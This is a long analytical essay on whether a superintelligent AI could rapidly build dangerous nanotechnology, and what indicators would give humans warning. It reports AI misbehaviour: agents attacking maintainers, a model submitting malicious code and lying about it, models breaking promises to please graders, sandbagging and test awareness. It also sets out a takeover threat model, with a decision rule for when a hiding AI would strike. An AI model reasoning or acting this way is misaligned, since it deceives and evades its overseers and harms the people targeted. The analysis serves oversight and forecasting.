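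## How much laboratory work can thinking replace?

In 2008 people told Yudkowsky that not even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and its function depends largely on the shape it folds into. Yudkowsky thought folding was the hardest step in his story of how an AI might get nanotechnology, so he claimed only that a superintelligence could solve it for special proteins, chosen because they fold predictably. Twelve years later AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that is not a superintelligence, largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of natural proteins.

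In 2023, Yudkowsky replied to the critic who had argued that a self-copying nanomachine would need a long run of experiments. He said the same kind of reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold. In both cases, a sceptic sees that nobody can calculate the result of many weak forces acting together, and concludes that no amount of thinking could predict it.

That is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what a superintelligence can't do. But it is only one case, and confident claims on the other side have also failed, including Yudkowsky's own guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Whether the case is evidence about nanomachines depends on how AlphaFold succeeded.

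### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold learned from examples which sequences of amino acids fold into which shapes, so it could predict a protein's shape without simulating the folding. Simulating the atoms directly had looked impossible because each step covers only about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). A protein can take milliseconds to fold, so one simulation takes about a trillion steps. AlphaFold's success supports Yudkowsky, since sceptics about nanotechnology also rely heavily on how slow the simulations are.

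AlphaFold saved an enormous amount of computing, but it learned from structures that people had spent decades measuring in laboratories. Researchers have been collecting these structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971, and it now holds hundreds of thousands. The head of the nanotechnology company who took part in the 2023 debate pointed out that nothing comparable exists for diamond-like machine parts, or for the reactions that would make them.

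Proteins are also unusually easy to learn from because nearly all of them use the same twenty amino acids, so what an AI learns from one protein helps it with the next. The 2023 critic noted that predicting a protein's shape falls far short of predicting what it will do.

An AI might make up for missing measurements by learning from slow but accurate calculations. Researchers already train models this way to estimate the forces between atoms. The company's head, who thought a one-shot build was out of the question, described one such model that had learned only from crystals but was very good at liquids and gases. If learning carries over as well to mechanosynthesis, the lack of data matters less. Testing this requires comparing the predictions with real reactions, and so far the Ottawa experiments have produced several hundred attempts at a handful of reactions.

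One defender of the one-shot build compared the sceptics to someone in the 1500s who says nobody will ever know what the sun is made of, because nobody can go there and take a sample. Chemists found out in the nineteenth century by splitting sunlight into its colours. This still took laboratory work, because they could interpret the colours only by comparing them with the light they had recorded from heating known elements.

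The participant who imagined ten thousand scientists thinking for a billion years suggested that a designer could make up for missing tests by over-engineering. Given everything written by 1900, those scientists might reinvent aeroplanes and rockets without a single trial by making every part much stronger than necessary. This works well for a wing. A chemist can't strengthen a bond by making it thicker, but can choose reactions that favour the wanted outcome by a wide margin, as the Ottawa team did when it exchanged germanium for carbon. It is unknown how many of the reactions in an assembler would allow such a margin.

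### How often AI-designed proteins work

Designing a protein is the reverse of predicting one, since the designer starts with a function and looks for a sequence that will perform it. In November 2026 OpenAI published a test of how often its GPT-6 models succeed at this. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, each marked where a new small protein should attach, and wrote code to generate suitable shapes. A research company, Onava, then made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them, or about 11 percent, bound to their targets.

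GPT-6.2 had help from specialised models in supplying the sequences and choosing which candidates to test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models of partly reproducing proteins from their training data. OpenAI's evidence against this is a pair of sequences that its model proposed for the same new shape. The two sequences differed in 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

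The success rate depended heavily on how much of the design was new. When OpenAI asked for changes to the parts of existing antibodies that grip their target, 128 of 182 redesigns (70 percent) bound. Of 107 proteins built to three shapes that nobody had made before, 14 (13 percent) bound. A nanomachine not made of protein would be much further from the known examples than these designs were.

AI has done better than eleven percent. In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude run whole design campaigns: it studied each target, chose where the protein should attach, ran the design software and ranked the results. According to Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas*, 354 of 1,320 designs (27 percent) bound, and the best setup reached 35 percent. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* reports that Chai-2, a specialised model, succeeded with 68 percent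 of its small proteins but only 16 percent of its new antibodies.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that Claude can design these proteins as well as or better than leading human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, 40 percent of Claude's designs for one target worked, compared with 3.7 percent of those entered by people in a competition on the same target. Nobody gave human experts the same tools and budget, so the comparison is loose.

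Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that Claude used software that protein designers use every day and had not learned any new protein physics. Claude also had a written guide of about 30,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words) on how to run a design campaign and what tends to go wrong. The main design programs had been trained on data from the Protein Data Bank. The campaign therefore shows AI taking over the work of skilled designers in a field where the measurements already exist.

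One of Claude's failures is especially relevant to a one-shot build. None of its 90 designs for a bacterial protein that binds the sugar maltose worked, though the scores from its software had shown little sign of trouble. Claude needed laboratory tests to discover that the scores were wrong, and could not have worked this out by thinking harder about them.

### Many tries at one part, one try at ten

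If each design works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

At *p* = 0.11, a designer needs 26 designs to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The competition entrants, at 3.7 percent, would have needed 80, and Claude, at 40 percent, would have needed 6. Testing fewer designs saves a lot of material but almost no time, because a modern laboratory can test either number of small proteins in a single batch.

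But if a machine has several new parts that must all work the first time, the chance of success is *p* raised to the power of the number of parts. For ten parts at 11 percent, that is about 2.6 in ten billion.

| Success rate for each part | Ten parts all work first time | A hundred parts all work first time |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (GPT-6.2's new binding proteins) | 2.6 in ten billion | effectively never |
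| 70% (OpenAI's redesigned antibodies) | 3% | effectively never |
| 90% | 35% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A builder who can test the parts separately avoids most of this. With 46 versions of each of the ten parts, there is a 95 percent chance that every part has at least one working version. That comes to 460 designs, about a third of the number in Claude's campaign, and a laboratory could test them all in one round. A single round of testing therefore makes a hopeless project likely to succeed in producing the separate parts, though the builder must still find out whether they work together.

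These figures are based on the assumption that each design succeeds or fails independently, which the experiments show is wrong. Chai-2 designed about 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets, and half of the targets had at least one success. If each antibody had had an independent 16 percent chance, about 97 percent of the targets would have had one. Similarly, if each of Claude's designs had had the campaign's average chance of success, the odds against 90 failures in a row would have been more than a trillion to one.

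Designs for the same target evidently tend to fail together, probably because they share a mistake. So making more of them doesn't help much, and the designer has to learn what the mistake was and try again. But an AI that had mastered the chemistry of one part might well have mastered the chemistry of the other nine, and then all ten would succeed together more often than the table suggests.

The disagreement about one-shot builds is mainly about which row of the table a superintelligence would belong in, and nobody knows. Yudkowsky's one-week story requires it to be in roughly the last two rows for kinds of parts that nobody has ever made. His critics expect even a superintelligence to start much higher in the table and move down only by testing. Today's rates don't settle this, because they come from much weaker systems working on much better understood material.

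### A laboratory run by GPT-5

Even if an AI needs many rounds of experiments, it might run them quickly and with little human help. The best-documented attempt involved making proteins outside living cells, which biologists do by breaking bacteria open and adding DNA and a mixture of other ingredients to the extract. There are so many possible mixtures that finding a cheap one takes many trials. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found a cheaper mixture by directing an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston.

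In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 chose mixtures for making a test protein and a program checked that the laboratory could make them. Robots dispensed the liquids into plates with 384 small wells, usually left them to react for twenty hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed, since the protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote up its ideas in a notebook and designed the next round. Six rounds took six months and tested about 36,000 mixtures. They lowered the cost of the protein to $422 a gram, from $698 for the best published recipe.

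GPT-5 designed the first round of 7,502 mixtures by thinking alone, with no results or example recipes. Each later round lowered the cost, and by the fourth, many mixtures were cheaper than the published recipe was in the same kind of plate. By then the staff had also given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper that described the recipe. Thinking did contribute something, because GPT-5 had suggested several of the published recipe's important ingredients before it had these.

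The staff wrote the robots' operating instructions, prepared and loaded the chemicals, bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had requested, and improved both the DNA and the bacterial extract. In the first round, identical mixtures in the same plate gave results that varied by more than 40 percent. GPT-5 flagged this in its notebook, but the staff changed the chemical stocks and tested them by hand until the robots could dispense them accurately. No calculation about the protein would have revealed this problem, which was the same sort of practical trouble that Moriarty's group had with its microscope tips.

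Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had basic design errors. In one, a unit-conversion mistake filled every well with nothing but two sugars. But when the team tried one of the best recipes with twelve other proteins, the recipe produced detectable amounts of nine, and only six of those in amounts large enough to show up on a standard test. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had developed the previous best recipe, still told Scientific American that the result was a pretty big deal. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and a current model would probably need fewer rounds.

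### What the robots can't do yet

Automated laboratories are older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the cycle they all follow, in which software picks an experiment, machines run it, and the software uses the result to pick the next. By 2024, a system called SAMPLE had designed, built and tested proteins this way. Language models make such laboratories easier to instruct, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that they don't replace the engineering the laboratories depend on. Some laboratories connect easily to an AI but can perform only a narrow range of tasks, while others have dexterous robots that an AI can't easily control.

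Ginkgo's laboratory can do only a narrow range of work. Its robots move plates of liquid between instruments, which works well for proteins but can't prepare a diamond surface. Other systems deliberately keep a person involved. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) does not count one of them, AutoLabs, as fully autonomous, because a person has to approve each procedure before the hardware runs it.

Claude's protein campaign had a similar division of labour. IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions* reports that automated systems and human operators made the DNA, produced the proteins and measured the binding. The operators matter as much as the robots to an official who wants to know whether anyone would notice something being built. They worked for two outside companies and received the sequences without being told which model or campaign they came from. They would have known that somebody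 was designing proteins, though not necessarily why.

General-purpose robots could eventually take over the loading and preparing. But if they are still up to a year away from folding laundry at human speed, as Erdil forecast in November, they are probably further from handling delicate scientific equipment.

### Stages, rounds and days

The length of a build depends on how many stages it has, how many rounds of experiments each stage needs, and how long a round takes:

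**build time = stages × rounds per stage × days per round**

Suppose there are five stages, with eight rounds in each and five days to a round. The build takes 5 × 8 × 5 = 200 days. An AI that got every stage right in one round would finish in 25. (These figures are invented, and real stages might differ greatly in length.)

Five days is fast by present standards. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* says the company tested 1,260 of Claude's designs in under three weeks. Chai-2's developers got from design to laboratory result in under two weeks. The last three rounds of the GPT-5 experiment took two months, or about twenty days each.

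| Days per round | Eight rounds per stage | One round per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 days | 25 days |
| 14 | 560 days | 70 days |
| 20 | 800 days | 100 days |

If people need three months to respond, they can stop any build in the middle column, provided they recognise the signs early enough. When each round takes five days, they have about 110 days from the start of the build to do so. In the right-hand column, they can stop only the slowest build, and only if they recognise it within ten days of its start.

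Thinking faster makes little difference to these totals. Suppose that each five-day round includes one day of analysing results and designing the next experiment, and four days of laboratory work. An AI that did the analysis and design a hundred times faster would shorten the 200-day build to about 160 days. A better designer would save much more time by needing fewer rounds. Halving the number of rounds would cut the build to 100 days, even if the AI worked no faster.

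Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could run many tests at once, which would also reduce the number of rounds. An AI that doesn't know which of fifty explanations is right can test all fifty together. But it can't run successive stages together, because each stage starts with the products of the one before. One defender of the one-shot build added that a plan could include experiments, so that nobody would have to send results back to the AI and wait for new instructions. That might shorten a round considerably, but bacteria would still take a night to grow, and the AI would have to foresee every result that required a change of plan.

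### Drexler's long chain

Drexler's view gives some support to both sides. He thinks AI has made protein design tractable, but that a long chain of developments remains. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he describes this chain as starting with systems of engineered proteins and then going through several more generations of materials and devices.

But he also expects design, rather than laboratory work, to be the bottleneck again further along the chain, with AI determining how fast the work goes. He is confident partly because existing software can easily model the nanoscale machinery. The head of the nanotechnology company partly agreed, saying that rigid, fairly large, slow-moving parts behave predictably enough for simulations that need little computing power, and that AI could make designing them far more productive. The company's head did not think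 the same was true of the chemical reactions that would make the parts, and expected those to take years of laboratory work whether a person or a machine was in charge.

If both are right, some stages would be harder than others. An AI following Drexler's route would begin with proteins, for which it has excellent data, and might finish the first stage in a round or two of experiments. It would then move on to materials that hardly anyone has measured, which would take many more rounds. Those later rounds might be shorter, though, because each generation of devices should also be a better tool for running experiments. A quick early stage would therefore be poor evidence of how long the whole build would take.

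Drexler thinks the question matters less than it might seem. He regards AI as pivotal and nanotechnology as secondary, because more ordinary advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects.

### The estimates nobody has made

The three figures in the formula are the kind Epoch AI had in mind in July 2026, when it proposed that researchers estimate how long AI would need to develop a named technology. Researchers would state how many AI workers there are, how fast they run, and what equipment they can use to act on the physical world. For nanotechnology, they might first assume a large number of AI systems that match human experts and work at human speed, and then estimate how much sooner those systems would finish if they worked a hundred times faster.

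Epoch AI found that almost nobody is doing this. The only public exception it knew of was Binder's solar power design. Engineers have a tradition of working out in detail what future machines could do, as in *Nanosystems*, but they have rarely included explicit assumptions about AI.

Epoch AI defends the method with some past successes. In 1903 the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder couldn't. He was right, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to make the point and that failures might be much more common. Tsiolkovsky's equation couldn't predict how many engines would blow up during development, and Epoch AI says that such studies are better at showing that a route exists than at predicting when anyone will complete it.

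For dangerous nanotechnology, someone could make a reasonable start on two of the three figures, the number of stages and the length of each round. Drexler described a sequence of stages in 1992, and laboratories now publish how long their rounds take. The number of rounds per stage is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how good the AI is and on properties of the materials that nobody has measured yet. An estimate could still give a range. If all the stages together would take more than a year even at one round each, the official would have time to act however good the AI was. How good the AI was would also hardly matter if eight rounds per stage would take less than three months in total, because the response would be too slow anyway.

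## Whether an AI would hide its preparations or give itself away

If an AI hid the first four months of a 200-day build, people would have only about 80 days left, which is too short for a response that takes three months. So the official in March needs to know both what the AI can build and whether it would hide the work.

### Covert preparation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom divided an AI takeover into four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI that can help improve itself. In the second, the AI takes over most of that work and becomes superintelligent. In the third, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan and may hide its intentions so that its programmers don't shut it down. In the fourth, overt implementation, it is powerful enough to carry out the plan openly. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds that the AI would pretend to be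 nice while it prepared, and that it might begin the open phase by killing people to remove opposition.

For nanotechnology, it matters whether the AI builds the device in the covert phase or the open phase. SuperSummary's study guide to the book puts the deployment of advanced technology in the covert phase. In that case, the device would already work when the AI stopped hiding, so the open phase would give no usable warning.

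Bostrom's AI is already strongly superintelligent when the covert phase begins. He also limits his conclusion to an AI without intellectual peers, in a world where people haven't arranged effective safety measures in advance. An AI that can design dangerous nanotechnology might not meet these conditions, since it could be brilliant at chemistry but only fairly good at deceiving people, or its developers could have equally clever AIs checking its work.

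### From 95 percent to certainty

Yudkowsky expects some hiding to begin earlier and to look like good behaviour. In his exchange with Christiano, he described a "little AI" that partly understands its situation and avoids some of the things its operators would object to, which would probably please them. He thought that an AI able to conceal 95 percent of its actions would wait and one able to conceal everything would strike, but that the second might come only two hours after the first. Even the second might hold back until it was very certain of its concealment.

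A simple model shows how a small improvement could change an AI's behaviour so much. Suppose success is worth *G* to the AI and discovery would cost it *L*. If *p* is the chance that nobody discovers the plan in time, acting is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means when

***p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)**

If discovery is nine times as bad for the AI as success is good, it acts only when *p* is above 90 percent. But a plan consists of many actions, and people may need to discover only one of them. The table gives the chance that a whole plan stays hidden if the actions are independent. (The figures are invented.)

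| Chance of hiding each action | Plan of 50 actions stays hidden | Plan of 500 actions stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | effectively never |
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |

If an AI has a 99.7 percent chance of hiding each action, a plan of fifty actions has an 86 percent chance of staying hidden, which is too low for the AI to act. When its chance per action rises to 99.8 percent, the plan's chance rises to 90.5 percent, and the AI carries out the whole plan. Its skill has grown smoothly, but anyone watching its behaviour would have seen no change until it acted.

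The table also shows why a long build is harder to hide than a short one. An AI that needed hundreds of experiments wouldn't be willing to start until it was far better at concealment. Its caution would give people more time but no warning sign. The AI would also have to judge its own chances correctly, and it can't practise on the people it needs to fool without risking discovery.

This model leaves out a risk of waiting, which is that developers may shut the AI down or replace it with one that has other goals. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an article on a philosophy site, argues that an AI could be very patient because it doesn't age, but AI companies now release new models every few months. If an AI thinks there is an even chance that waiting will end as badly for it as discovery would, then in the example above it should act once its chance of success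 passes 45 percent. At that point, it would still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

### What training brings out

Christiano doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to use them. Developers train an AI by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An AI that held back its best work would score lower, so training would change it. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* concludes that before any AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, people will "definitely" have had systems that did something slightly less impressive.

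This reply is strong for skills that developers train and measure. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, the numbers that would let anyone run a copy, because of the model's cybersecurity risk. The company knew about the danger before outsiders could download the model. Protein design is similar, since developers publish how often their models' designs work.

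Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky is weaker for skills that nobody trains or tests. In 2018, explaining why human intelligence could have appeared so abruptly, Christiano himself wrote that the features of a technology that people aren't optimising "change rapidly all the time". The same may be true of an AI's untrained skills. Mechanosynthesis is hard to train directly because a computer can't mark the attempts, so an AI might instead acquire the skill as a by-product of training in chemistry, simulation and programming. Its developers would at least see it become very good at those three subjects, and it might turn out to be poor at mechanosynthesis if it had never practised it.

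One researcher replied to Christiano's essay that most powerful AIs might hide for the same practical reasons, whatever else they wanted. If they all held back on the same kind of task, training would have no impressive attempts to reward.

Even where the reply holds, it covers only what an AI can do, not what it wants. Christiano accepts that AIs with very different motives would do well in training, because doing well helps them keep their influence. If he is right on both points, the engineers in March would know that their AI could design the device but have learned very little about whether it intended to build one.

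In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, tested how training affects what models try to please. It took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, then trained them on invented documents about what the grader, the person or program that scores a model's answers, would reward. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

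| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version cared much more about the grader. That supports Christiano's view that training produces AIs eager to do whatever scores well, including impressive work. But it means that a model's honesty in front of a grader is poor evidence of what it would do if it thought nobody was grading. The experiment didn't involve any long-term plan.

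### Attempts that fail

An AI might also give itself away by trying too early. One critic of takeover stories argues that some minds at every level of intelligence behave foolishly, and that the most overconfident AI will act first. In the critic's simulation, a thousand AIs each estimate how many years they must prepare before they can defeat humanity. They actually need ten years, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The first attempt usually comes after about four years, so it fails and alerts everyone. With only ten AIs, the first attempt comes after about seven and a half years, and with three, it has a fair chance of coming late enough to succeed.

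The critic's result depends heavily on the AIs making separate mistakes. A thousand copies of one model would probably share the same misjudgement, so they would count as closer to one AI. Fast progress weakens the argument too. In another version, the earliest AIs needed about a century to prepare, while those built fifty years later needed only a year. The later ones struck first, with accurate estimates. The critic also accepts that the argument wouldn't work in an extremely fast takeoff.

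A more basic reply is that taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed are different abilities. If AIs become good at deception and at judging their chances first, they won't attempt a takeover until they are likely to win, even if every ability grows gradually. Similarly, a ship's captain may see no small mutinies before a large one, because a crew that wants to mutiny keeps quiet until it is strong enough. But mutinies sometimes fail because the crew misjudges its strength or someone reveals the plan.

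Nobody knows in which order the three abilities will develop. Developers have begun to examine some of them separately. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview separately on opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

The researcher who debated the mutiny example thought smaller incidents were much more likely than failed takeovers. If progress is gradual and the underlying problem isn't solved, the researcher gave a 90 percent chance of deliberate misconduct comparable to embezzlement, 60 percent for something as serious as an AI secretly planning to blow up a building, and 20 percent for a failed attempt to take over the world.

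Some of the smaller incidents have now happened. Anthropic (2026) describes an AI agent that publicly posted a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, to make the maintainer reconsider.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Mythos 5, running with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards, submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. An outside user spotted the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent denied wrongdoing, claimed to have corrected an accident, and continued the attack. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the website was probably real, yet it seems to have treated the developers there as part of the test. AISI's first analysis found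 mixed evidence about what the agent believed.

A capable AI acted rashly and a stranger caught it, which is roughly what the critic predicted. But the agent was trying to complete a test, and there is no evidence that it had a secret plan of its own that it might have waited to carry out. It was also working on a public website, where anyone could read the code.

Early failures are more likely to expose an AI that attacks computers or people than one that tries to build nanotechnology. If the first batch of proteins didn't work, the failure would look like any other unsuccessful experiment, and laboratory staff might not realise what the AI had attempted.

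An AI might also be too erratic to keep a long project hidden. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses work by Anthropic researchers who compared each model's repeated attempts at the same problem. The models' errors became more scattered as tasks got harder, whereas a model consistently pursuing the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time. The researchers expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of bad goals.

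Such an AI would probably make a slip during a 200-day build. Kinne objects that the researchers' method needs problems with known answers, so it can't measure how an AI behaves in open-ended work. Difficulty also depends on the AI, so a project on which today's models would make random errors might be easy for one that could design the device.

### What researchers could detect in 2026

In October 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that Z.ai's model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

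This is relevant to how long an AI would be willing to wait, because an AI that expects its successors to share its goals loses much less when its developers replace it and so has less reason to rush. But GLM-5.3 wasn't hiding a physical project, and Apollo Research could see the reasoning only because the model had written it down. In March, Apollo had cautioned that models might not always put their thoughts about grading and oversight into readable words.

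In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers don't want, was low. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sums up METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. METR agreed with the claim mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to safeguards or training. It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that aren't in the public version, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

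METR doubted whether Anthropic would notice a hidden plan, though it did not report finding one. That doubt matters here because once an AI can design the device, the limits on its abilities will no longer be reassuring. The review covers what a company can learn about its own AI, but an AI that needed outside laboratories would also have to hide its purpose from the people working there.

AISI later replayed its July scenario with other models. Newer Claude models attacked less and said more often that they were in a test. They may have attacked less because they were better behaved, or because they thought somebody was watching. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models do more covert harm when researchers remove their awareness of a test and less when researchers add it, which gives some support to the second explanation. However, AISI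 found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less, so its behaviour can't have depended only on thinking the target was fictional.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested and not say so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. It did so most in scenarios involving behaviour such as resisting shutdown or working with a high degree of autonomy, where its developers would most like to know how it really behaves.

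But a model that suspects it is being tested as often during real work as during tests can't use that suspicion to tell the two apart. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated assignments that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. Yudkowsky's argument implies that an AI in that position should keep waiting, because it can't be very certain that nobody is watching. Realistic tests could therefore delay a hidden build even if they never caught an AI doing anything wrong. This might work for laboratory projects too, since an AI would know the laboratory only through messages and data, which testers can invent. A much more capable AI might learn to tell tests from real use.

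None of these studies gave an AI a physical project to hide, but one investigation suggests how people might find such a project afterwards. In four other incidents, testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this search flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A similar search could find an AI's messages to a laboratory if the AI had run on its developer's computers and somebody thought to look for them.

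## Which indicators could show progress beforehand?

Nobody would search an AI's messages for orders to a laboratory without a reason for suspicion. An indicator, meaning something measurable that changes before an AI or its users reach a dangerous capability, could provide that reason. Officials would learn most from indicators that somebody had already been recording for a year or two, because a single reading doesn't show how fast an indicator is changing.

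The first five indicators in the table concern AI systems, and the last four concern the physical world. The figures for how much notice each one gives are rough guesses that assume progress continues at about its 2026 pace.

| Indicator | Comes before | Latest reading | Possible notice | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on harmless molecular design tasks | Design capability | 11–68% for new small binding proteins | Months to years | Skill with proteins may not carry over; an AI could fail on purpose |
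| Rounds of experiment per working design | A build too quick to stop | One for many small proteins; six for a cheaper protein recipe | Months to years | Early stages may be much easier than late ones |
| Planning and running laboratory work | A build the AI directs itself | GPT-5 directed a laboratory for six months, with staff helping | A year or more | Staff may fix mistakes without recording them |
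| Speed-up of AI research by AI | A fast takeoff | About 1.9 times faster progress at Anthropic, mostly due to AI; no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind | Months | Companies measure it differently and withhold evidence |
| Companies' danger thresholds | Release or heavy internal use of a dangerous model | One OpenAI model at the Critical level for cyberattacks | Days to months | Abilities outside the listed categories trigger nothing |
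| Milestones in atomically precise fabrication | The first assembler | 18 atoms; 84–97% success per step; no self-made part | Years, at human speed | Laboratories may stop publishing |
| Laboratory work done without people | A build with few witnesses | Robots move liquids; people load and prepare | Years | Automation in one field says little about another |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | First parts, if the build begins with proteins | Law unsettled at the start of 2026 | Days to weeks | Its purpose is to catch known biological hazards |
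| Unusual purchases of equipment | The later stages of a build | Has exposed a weapons plot in the past | Weeks to months | Most odd purchases are innocent |

### Design tests that endanger nobody

Researchers can test how well an AI designs molecules without having it design anything dangerous. Success rates for binding proteins already measure this for one kind of molecule, but the parts of an assembler would need their own test. Researchers could ask the AI to predict the results of experiments that a laboratory has finished but not yet published, so that it couldn't have found the answers in its training data. The Ottawa experiments, where simple bond strengths pointed to the wrong outcome, would make a hard test. An AI that consistently got such cases right could skip many experiments.

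The indicator to follow is the failure rate of an AI's designs for new parts. Suppose that 70 percent of the designs work, and that each part succeeds or fails independently. The table shows how reliable the designs must become before a machine has an even chance of working the first time, and how long that takes if the failure rate halves every six months or every month.

| New parts in the machine | Success rate needed for each part | Notice if failures halve every six months | Notice if failures halve every month |
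|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.3% | 13 months | 2 months |
| 100 | 99.3% | 33 months | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 99.93% | 53 months | 9 months |

The last stretch of progress would look unimpressive to most people on a graph of success rates, where a rise from 99.3 to 99.93 percent hardly shows. It would be easier to see on a graph of failure rates, because the same change cuts failures by a factor of ten.

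An AI could also spoil the test by handing in bad designs on purpose. Google considers this possibility in its tests of chemical and biological ability, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it. Mowshowitz notes that Google's new model shows much more awareness of being tested, which makes a low score harder to trust. A high score from a laboratory is easier to trust, because an AI can't fake a protein that binds. These tests can therefore prove that an AI has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

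### How many rounds, and how much help

The number of rounds of testing an AI needs is a better guide to how long a build would take than its success rate is. One round is already enough for many small proteins, but GPT-5 took six to find a cheap recipe for making a protein. Testers can compare these numbers only if they also record how many experiments each round included. GPT-5 could test thousands of mixtures per round, and a designer limited to fifty would have needed more rounds to learn as much.

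In the earlier example of a build with five stages and five-day rounds, each extra round per stage adds 25 days. If the response takes three months, people have 110 days to recognise a build that needs eight rounds per stage, 60 days at six rounds, and 10 days at four. At three rounds, the response takes longer than the build. On those figures, an official would want a faster response ready before AI needed only about four rounds per stage with materials as unfamiliar as an assembler's.

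AI will probably reach that point with proteins first, so somebody who watched only proteins could warn of danger years too early. An average over many materials could lead to a warning that comes too late, because it might stay high while an AI became very quick with one material, and a builder needs only one workable route.

A related indicator is how long an AI can run a laboratory before a person has to step in. The number of staff interventions in the GPT-5 experiment could be compared with counts for later models to see whether they need less help. This requires careful records, though. If a technician corrects a mistake without noting it, the AI looks more independent than it is, and a company selling automation has little reason to look for such omissions.

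### AI's contribution to its own progress

A speed-up in AI research would be a sign that every other capability might arrive sooner than people expected, but not that nanotechnology in particular was close.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for this indicator that can be met in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Or AI progress could reach twice its earlier rate in a way that looks likely to lead to further acceleration, with automated research as a plausible major cause.

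Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of AI by nine in a year, so progress at double the rate multiplies it by 81. If METR's measure of progress at Anthropic can be put on the same scale, its estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace corresponds to a factor of about 65 a year. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 times corresponds to factors of 27 to about 470.

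The best estimate was just below the threshold, but the range ran from well below it to far above it. Anthropic also requires a comparison with the fastest progress it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models, and METR's figure may not use the same comparison. The estimate is close enough to the threshold that the choice of method could decide whether the threshold is met.

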